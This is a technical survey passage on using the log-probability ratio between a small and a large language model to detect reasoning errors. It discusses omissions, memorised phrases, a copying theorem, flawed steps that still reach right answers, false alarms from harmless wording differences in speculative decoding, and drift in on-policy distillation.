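A step can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Suppose a model has to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. It writes, "If $n$ is even, both terms are even, so their sum is even. This completes the proof." The first sentence is true, but the proof is incomplete because it omits the case where $n$ is odd.

A log-ratio can sometimes show where the odd case is missing. After the first sentence, the large model may assign a high probability to "If", which would introduce that case. If the small model gave "This" a probability of 0.90 and the large model gave it 0.05, the probability ratio would be 18. The high score would be on "This", which is not itself an error, so a person checking the solution would have to work out what was missing.

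Other omitted steps could fit at several points in the text. Suppose pencils come only in packs of 12, at 3 dollars per pack, and the question is how much 30 pencils cost. The small model writes "30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, and 2.5 × 3 = 7.50". Both calculations are right, but the buyer needs three whole packs, which cost 9 dollars. A large model might mention this before the division, after it, or after the multiplication. If the large model gave this a 20% probability at each point, and the small model gave it almost none, the ratio for the small model's next token would be only about 1/0.8, or 1.25, each time. Ordinary differences in wording can produce ratios that high.

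A better large model would help if it assigned high probability to the missing text at a particular point. Having it write its own solution may work better, because the two answers will differ even when no single token looks suspicious. Similarly, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) generates several solutions to the same problem and combines them, keeping the steps that many of them share. A step missing from one solution can then come from another, but a step that they all leave out will still be missing.

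Omissions also need separate tests, because a detector's score on arithmetic slips doesn't measure how often it notices an ignored condition. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* used PRMBench, a benchmark for judging reasoning steps that tests missing conditions separately from invalid logic and redundant steps.

### Memorised patterns

Zhao and colleagues suggested that a model may confidently write a wrong token because that token often followed similar words in training, but they didn't check their models' training data. Li and colleagues could check because they used OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers have published its training text.

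For each token, Li and colleagues took the 20 continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability. They ranked these by that probability and by how often each had followed the preceding words in the training text, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A high correlation suggests that the model was following a familiar phrase. They calculated two similar scores, one for associations with words in the question and one for associations with words earlier in the solution.

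In one example, the model had to count how many times the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The score for the words just before this was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for earlier parts of the solution and 0.03 for the question. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the familiar wording may have influenced the model more than the actual count did.

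The immediately preceding words had the highest of the three scores for up to 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task. This doesn't show that familiar phrases caused those errors, because one score is always the highest, even when all three are low, and a correlation doesn't show that the model would have been right without the pattern. Li and colleagues also found that memorisation often helped the model on ordinary problems. It contributed to errors more often when they made the problems less familiar, for example by using larger numbers or binary arithmetic. These changes reduced accuracy on GSM8K problems from 82.0% to 25.6%.

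The study also did not select for confident errors. The model always wrote its most probable token, but that token could have had a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. It therefore shows that familiar patterns can accompany wrong tokens, but not how many of those wrong tokens would have had low perplexity.

Li and colleagues did not have a second model score the errors. A larger model could detect them if it relied more on the list and less on the phrase. But if it had learned the same pattern from similar training text, it might also assign the wrong number a high probability, and the two models would share the error. A large model with different training data might therefore be a better checker than one that is only larger.

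### Small slips in long, predictable text

The copying proof by Veličković and colleagues shows an extreme case in which averaging hides a mistake. The full theorem doesn't require the model to be completely certain.

 Suppose the model can copy one endless pattern, such as all zeros, correctly at every length, and always gives the correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then for any positive $\epsilon$, however small, and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is another string $\beta_N$ that the model copies incorrectly even though

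$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model gives each zero a probability of at least 0.99, the perplexity on the string it fails to copy can be as low as about 1.01.

The proof relies on a continuity property of transformers, which means that changing one bit in a very long input barely changes the model's predictions. The result applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, with most of the position encodings in common use. It assumes greedy decoding and a lower limit on token probabilities, so that one token can't make the average infinite. The most demanding assumption is that the model copies the first pattern confidently at every length. A similar result holds for random sampling as long as the model is certain enough that it is unlikely to write a wrong bit by accident.

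In tests on Gemma 3 4B and a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, the probability of correctly writing a final 1 after a run of zeros fell sharply as the strings grew longer. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted that the output would end too early.

The theorem concerns perplexity on the correct text, but an error detector measures perplexity on the text the small model wrote. This makes the error in the copying task even harder to detect. Suppose a model is copying 999 zeros followed by a 1. It gives each of those zeros a probability of 1, and at the final position it gives 0 a probability of 0.999 and 1 a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity on the correct string is about 1.007, because the one improbable token is averaged over 1,000. Its perplexity on the string of zeros it writes is almost exactly 1, because the incorrect final zero also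 had a high probability.

Now suppose a large model reads those zeros and gives the final one a probability of only 0.001. The ratio for that token is 999, but the perplexity ratio for the whole string is

$$999^{1/1000} \approx 1.007$$

A better large model would barely change this. If it lowered the probability of the wrong zero to 0.00001, the ratio would still be only about 1.012. Using the highest token ratio or scoring shorter pieces of text would help much more.

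The theorem doesn't establish any of this for two-model ratios, because it covers one model at a time. If the large model also copies zeros confidently at every length, it must have failures of its own, but the theorem doesn't show whether the two models fail on the same string at a given length. It also doesn't determine how often low perplexity accompanies an error in ordinary reasoning, or how long a string has to be before the problem appears.

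### Why checking final answers hides misses

Many studies label a whole solution as right or wrong by its final answer, which hides mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer anyway. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. The model multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes that 80 × 0.2 is 12. The product should be 16, but 12 is the right answer to the question.

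When a solution contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer, a test based on final answers records a false alarm if the detector flags the step and no miss if the detector overlooks it. Suppose 100 solutions have right answers, but 20 of them contain a wrong step. A detector that flags 12 of those 20 has caught 12 errors and missed eight, but the test would report 12 false alarms and no misses.

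Advani tried to measure how often models reach right answers with flawed reasoning, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, science questions and questions that require combining facts. Three larger models scored each step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong. Advani counted a solution as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% to 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. On GSM8K alone, the range was 44% to 63%.

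The threshold makes these rates hard to interpret. One wrong step lowers the average to 0.75 in a four-step solution, which counts as flawed, but to exactly 0.8 in a five-step solution, which passes. The method can therefore miss a serious error in a long solution but fail a solution with several minor flaws. The judges were also language models, with substantial but incomplete agreement.

*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) instead used three expert annotators, who marked the first error in 2,421 model solutions to commonsense questions. The solutions came from seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The annotators' agreement was very high on a sample that all three marked. On average, 17.9% of solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, with a range of 14.7% to 24.0% across datasets.

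Molfese and colleagues usually describe these figures as shares of all solutions, but once describe them as shares of the flawed solutions. If they are shares of all solutions, about 30% of the right answers in the dataset had flawed reasoning. This is still well below Advani's rates, but the two studies used different questions, models and definitions of a flaw. Both show that a right answer is weak evidence that every step was correct.

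False or unverifiable facts made up 42% to 62% of the first errors in ReTraceQA. The rest were invalid inferences or misunderstandings of the question. A model can state a false fact as fluently as a true one, so a score from a large model with better knowledge may be more useful for detecting false facts than the small model's own perplexity. ReTraceQA did not test either score.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in solutions. Of the 877 solutions with defects, 505 still had the right answer. Defects were usually less serious when the answer was right. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution with a right answer and 2.31 per solution with a wrong one.

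*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each final answer depended on and found that most wrong steps were not among them. Some belonged to lines of reasoning that the model later abandoned, and others to temporary assumptions or side checks. A model can also recover from an error by luck, which is easier on multiple-choice questions. It may write the wrong structure for a molecule and still choose the right option because there are only a few.

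## Why are sound steps flagged as errors?

A perplexity ratio is high when the large model would probably have written something else. The small model may have made a mistake, or it may have used different wording, notation, order or method. The ratio alone doesn't show which, so a threshold that catches mistakes will also flag some sound steps.

### Two valid derivations

Suppose the small model solves 18 × 25 by writing "Halve 18 and double 25 to get 9 × 50, which is 450." The large model would normally add 18 × 20 = 360 and 18 × 5 = 90. Both methods are valid. The probabilities below are invented.

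| Token | Small model's probability | Large model's probability | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 450 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

"Halve" has a higher log-ratio than "Add" did in the shirt problem, where "Add" led to the wrong price. If the step has 16 tokens and the two models agree on the other 15, the step's perplexity ratio is 1.22, which is above the cut-off of 1.15 used in earlier examples.

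A false alarm can occur when the large model splits its probability evenly among several tokens. Suppose it gives five opening words, including "So", a probability of 0.20 each, while the small model gives "So" 0.95. The ratio for "So" is 4.75, although the large model gives no other word a higher probability.

### Correct drafts that large models reject

The acceptance rule in speculative decoding compares the same two probabilities, so research on rejected drafts shows how often harmless differences look like errors. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) had Llama 405B check answers by GPT-4o, a strong model from another company, to questions that included GSM8K problems, programming tasks and general requests. Llama 405B accepted an average of about two tokens before the first rejection, compared with 6.3 when the much weaker Llama 8B wrote the drafts in ordinary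 speculative decoding. The two procedures differed slightly, but GPT-4o clearly didn't get more of its text accepted. Llama 405B also rejected many tokens in summaries that people had written for Wikipedia.

The GPT-4o test was stricter than a threshold on the log-ratio, because a token passed only if it was Llama 405B's most probable choice. It also stopped at the first rejection, and the opening words of an answer are usually the easiest to vary. The result therefore can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for reasoning steps.

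The same problem occurs in longer passages. *Beyond Tokens* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the meaning of what a small and a large model would say next. In 56.5% of the cases studied, the meaning was the same, but speculative decoding still rejected the draft because of small differences in its tokens.

Differences in notation also cause rejections. *Calibrated Speculative Decoding* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model that writes "x" for multiplication where the large model is more likely to write an asterisk. The large model rejects the symbol, and the correct calculation after it is discarded too. Across 28,000 news summaries and mathematics problems, the most frequent 20% of mismatched token pairs accounted for 69% of rejections.

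A fixed list of harmless substitutions wouldn't solve this. For the same pair of tokens, the large model sometimes gave the rejected token nearly the same probability as its preferred token, and sometimes less than a ten-billionth of it. Swapping "a" for "the" may be harmless in one sentence and change the meaning of another.

### Telling harmless differences from mistakes

The simplest remedy is a more lenient threshold. Bachmann and colleagues accepted any token that was among the large model's few most probable choices, and accuracy was barely better than the small model's.

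The researchers' remedy uses the large model's internal state after it has processed a token, instead of the probability it gave the token beforehand. When they forced Llama 405B to begin an answer with "The capital of France is Berlin", it then generated text calling this a joke and giving Paris as the capital. This suggested that the model's internal state contains information about the mistake. They collected 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, marked the mistaken tokens by hand, and trained a small classifier on the large model's internal states.

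This classifier raised the average number of accepted tokens from 6.3 to 19.7 for Llama 8B and 405B, and accuracy stayed almost the same, so most of the additional tokens must have been harmless. But the classifier depends on its training examples. When it was trained without programming examples, accuracy on a programming benchmark fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, compared with 71.3% for the small model.

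Zhou and colleagues avoid training a classifier. Their system remembers which substitutions are common and accepts a rejected token $y$ in place of the large model's replacement $t^*$ if the pair is on the list and

$$\frac{p_L(y)}{p_L(t^*)} \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Both probabilities come from the large model, so the small model's strong preference for a word can't cause a false alarm. In the example with five equally good openings, the value for "So" is 1.

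For Llama models of 1 and 70 billion parameters, this raised the speed on MATH500 from 1.89 to 2.33 times the large model's normal speed, and accuracy from 45.4% to 48.0%. The list of substitutions may not have caused the accuracy gain, because a simpler method that only loosened the acceptance rule scored 49.4%.

*JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL divergence between the two models' full distributions. When the divergence is small, the system keeps the small model's token even if ordinary speculative decoding would reject it. If the large model gives one token a probability above 0.9, the ordinary rule applies. On GSM8K, the average number of accepted tokens rose from 10.61 to 17.35 with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by about 2%. With models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 13.35 to 30.55, and accuracy fell by about 1%.

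The divergence also rose steadily with the scores of AutoJudge, a classifier trained to recognise tokens that affect the final answer. But the labels AutoJudge was trained on are unreliable. Each one comes from replacing a token, letting the model finish and checking whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues repeated this four times and found that only 25.4% of tokens were consistently critical. The same replacement can change the answer in one run but not in another, because the model sometimes recovers from it.

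Dong and colleagues go furthest in ignoring wording. If $M$ is the set of all passages that express the same meaning as a passage $s$, the probability of that meaning is

$$P(\text{meaning of } s) = \sum_{s' \in M} p(s' \mid \text{prefix})$$

There are too many possible passages to list, so the researchers sampled many continuations, grouped those that implied each other, and trained a small network to predict each group's share from a model's internal state. Their system compares the two models' probabilities for the meaning of a whole passage. It ran up to 2.7 times as fast as the large model alone.

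This should help with "6 plus 1 equals 7" and "6 + 1 = 7", which mean the same thing. It doesn't directly help with the 18 × 25 example, because halving one number and doubling the other has a different meaning from adding two products. A detector has to assess the mathematics to recognise that both methods are correct.

These remedies are all meant to make generation faster. Their success shows that many rejections are unnecessary, but none of the four studies measured how many correct reasoning steps a perplexity ratio would flag.

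### Unfamiliar solutions by students

Human-written reasoning is an extreme test of how a model scores reasoning it wouldn't have written. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers from high-school students to 14 exam problems and had language models write another 224 answers to the same problems. Experts graded both sets. The researchers then split the parts that lost marks into steps and measured each step's perplexity under three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

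| Scoring model | Students' steps | Machine-written steps | Students' steps after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0 | 16.6 | 260.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4 | 11.2 | 400.8 |
| InternLM3-8B | 10.6 | 6.5 | 79.6 |

Each result here is a perplexity under a single scoring model, not a perplexity ratio. The students' steps were less predictable under all three models. The proposed remedy, rewriting the steps in a standard textbook style while preserving their mathematics and mistakes, made them even less predictable. Mao and colleagues conclude that unusual presentation isn't the main cause.

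The rewriting test is weaker evidence than it seems. The instructions required formal language, step labels and mathematical typesetting, all of which can introduce improbable tokens. Software also transcribed the students' handwriting, which may have added unusual text. The paper defines the calculation so that the scoring model conditions only on the earlier steps in the same part of the solution, not on the exam question, so missing context may have made some steps surprising.

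The steps also came from parts of solutions that had lost marks, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate for correct steps. But they show that perplexity can differ greatly between two sets of flawed solutions to the same problems, depending on who wrote them.

Dividing by another model's perplexity might not remove the effect of unfamiliar text. Qwen3-8B's average perplexity was 8.5 times InternLM3-8B's on the students' steps, but 2.6 times on the machine-written ones. This is only a hint that the division works less well on unfamiliar text, because the models have different tokenizers and a few extreme steps can dominate an average. A small model's solutions should usually be closer than a student's to what a large model would write.

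Language models sometimes grade unfamiliar reasoning too generously. When Mao and colleagues asked models to grade the students' solutions, the best model matched the experts' scores on 37.9% of them, while a second human grader matched 82% of a sample. In all four disagreements described in detail, the model was too generous. For a solution with a basic trigonometric error, the expert gave 2 points out of 14 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 11. QwQ-32B was far harsher in Zhao and colleagues' test of prompted judges.

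### Scoring text that has drifted

A large model's probabilities are most useful when the text so far resembles something it might have written, which becomes less likely as a small model's solution gets longer. The problem is visible in on-policy distillation, which trains the small model on these log-ratios, so misleading scores can damage the training. In these studies, "large" refers to the model that does the scoring, which is sometimes no bigger than the model it trains.

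Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B, a stronger reasoning model built from it. At the start of training, most of the weaker model's tokens had positive log-ratios, so a detector that flagged every token with a ratio above 1 would have flagged most of its text. The gaps between the two models' log-probabilities also varied more later in the solutions, so a threshold that suits the beginning may raise more false alarms near the end.

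Drift can also hide errors. In one example, the small model got stuck repeating itself, but the large model kept giving the repeated tokens high probability because another repetition is predictable once a loop has started.

Some false alarms arose because the two models split text into tokens differently. The small model wrote the marker that opens a reasoning section as three tokens, an opening bracket, the word "think" and a closing bracket. The large model splits the same characters differently, so it gave the first bracket a low probability. Leaving such markers out of the comparison raised the trained model's average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%.

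The second remedy compares the two models' probabilities over the large model's $K$ most probable tokens instead of scoring only the token the small model wrote. If $T$ is this set and $\hat{p}$ is a probability rescaled to sum to 1 within it, the score is

$$\sum_{v \in T} \hat{p}_S(v) \log \frac{\hat{p}_S(v)}{\hat{p}_L(v)}$$

Average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 41.7% with this comparison, and from 34.8% to 41.7% when training also included tasks in a simulated household.

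These gains are less secure than they look from the averages. In the mathematics-only experiment, two contests with 30 problems each accounted for most of both improvements. Leaving out the markers raised the AIME24 score from 10.0% to 26.7%, or five more problems. The second remedy also depended on avoiding very improbable tokens when the small model wrote its solutions. Without that restriction, AIME24 accuracy over 32 attempts was 17.7%, below the 20.4% for ordinary single-token scoring. Adding the restriction raised accuracy to 23.6%.

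Like the exact KL divergence, the comparison over $K$ tokens ignores which token the small model wrote, which is a drawback for finding errors.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* measured drift more directly. The researchers cut the small model's long solutions at different points and had the large model continue. When the cut came after 1,000 tokens, the large model's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the small model's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Some solutions may have been impossible to correct by then. But if a large model can't reach the right answer from a point, its probabilities there are a poor guide to which next token is sound.

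Training worked best when solutions were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable, and the instability began at the end of the solutions and spread towards the beginning. An error detector could give less weight to high ratios late in a long solution, although the study didn't test this.

### Different habits of reasoning

How well a large model guides a small one can depend on more than its accuracy. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compared two 4-billion-parameter models with similar accuracy as guides for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Results were better throughout training with the guide whose most probable tokens overlapped more with the small model's. The researchers call this having compatible thinking patterns.

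Another experiment shows how such scores can penalise good reasoning. The small model was JustRL-1.5B, a version of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B improved through reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained it on scores from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it lost nearly all its gains. They then repeated the experiment with scores from the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, which was slightly more accurate than JustRL-1.5B, and the small model fell to about the same level as in the first experiment. Both scoring models must have given low probability to some of the choices that had made JustRL-1.5B more accurate.

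A larger model from the same family may share many of the smaller model's tendencies and so add little new information. A shared tokenizer doesn't guarantee that the larger model can recognise a better method.

The study proposes two ways to make the models more similar. One is to train the small model on 200,000 of the large model's solutions before using the log-ratios. The other is to use problems, or a prompt format, from the large model's own training. Both improved accuracy over the same distillation without them. Changing the prompt format would also be easy in a scoring pass. Training the small model to imitate the large one could make error detection worse, however, because the two models might then make more of the same mistakes.

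The scores can contain information about errors even when they are a poor guide for training. The researchers averaged the log-ratio over each whole solution by DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which ranks solutions in the same order as the perplexity ratio, and tested how well this average separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.73 with JustRL-1.5B as the scoring model and 0.75 with DeepSeek-R1-7B, although only JustRL-1.5B was useful for training.

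This tests the two-model ratio directly, but on whole answers. Gorbett and Jana's cross-model perplexity performed worse on GSM8K, though with different models and problems. The ratio may succeed partly because hard problems could cause both more wrong answers and more disagreement between models.

### Scoring with the solution in view

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that showing the large model the correct solution before it scores the small model's work can lead it to penalise the words a model uses when it starts to check itself. They had Qwen3-8B score the same solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with and without a reference solution.

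Without the reference, Qwen3-8B generally gave reasonable probability to words such as "wait" and "but" at points where the small model reconsidered its work, but their probability fell sharply when the reference was included. In one solution that ended with a wrong answer, the log-ratios for "But" and "wait" were 1.96 and 4.97 (ratios of about 7 and 144). A solution that reached the right answer contained a "but" with a log-ratio of 12.70. That token alone would give a 40-token step a perplexity ratio of 1.37, even if every other token had a log-ratio of zero.

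A likely explanation is that a model given the solution rarely needs to hesitate, whereas the small model has to find the solution and may need to check a doubtful step. A detector that used scores from the model given the solution could therefore flag the point where the small model starts to correct an error. The published examples are only three short passages, but the training results are consistent with them. Ordinary distillation from Qwen3-8B raised the small model's average accuracy on three contests from 37.2% to 39.2%. When Qwen3-8B was also given the reference solutions, accuracy fell to 35.0%, and the small model wrote "wait" about a third less often than before training.

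Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that losing these words lowered accuracy. They offer no complete remedy, though showing the scoring model only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. In *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model scores its own solutions with access to a reference, and the researchers adjust its internal state during scoring to encourage reconsideration and discourage appeals to the reference. This restored the trained model's original rate of reconsideration and made it more accurate on contest problems than the same training without the adjustment.
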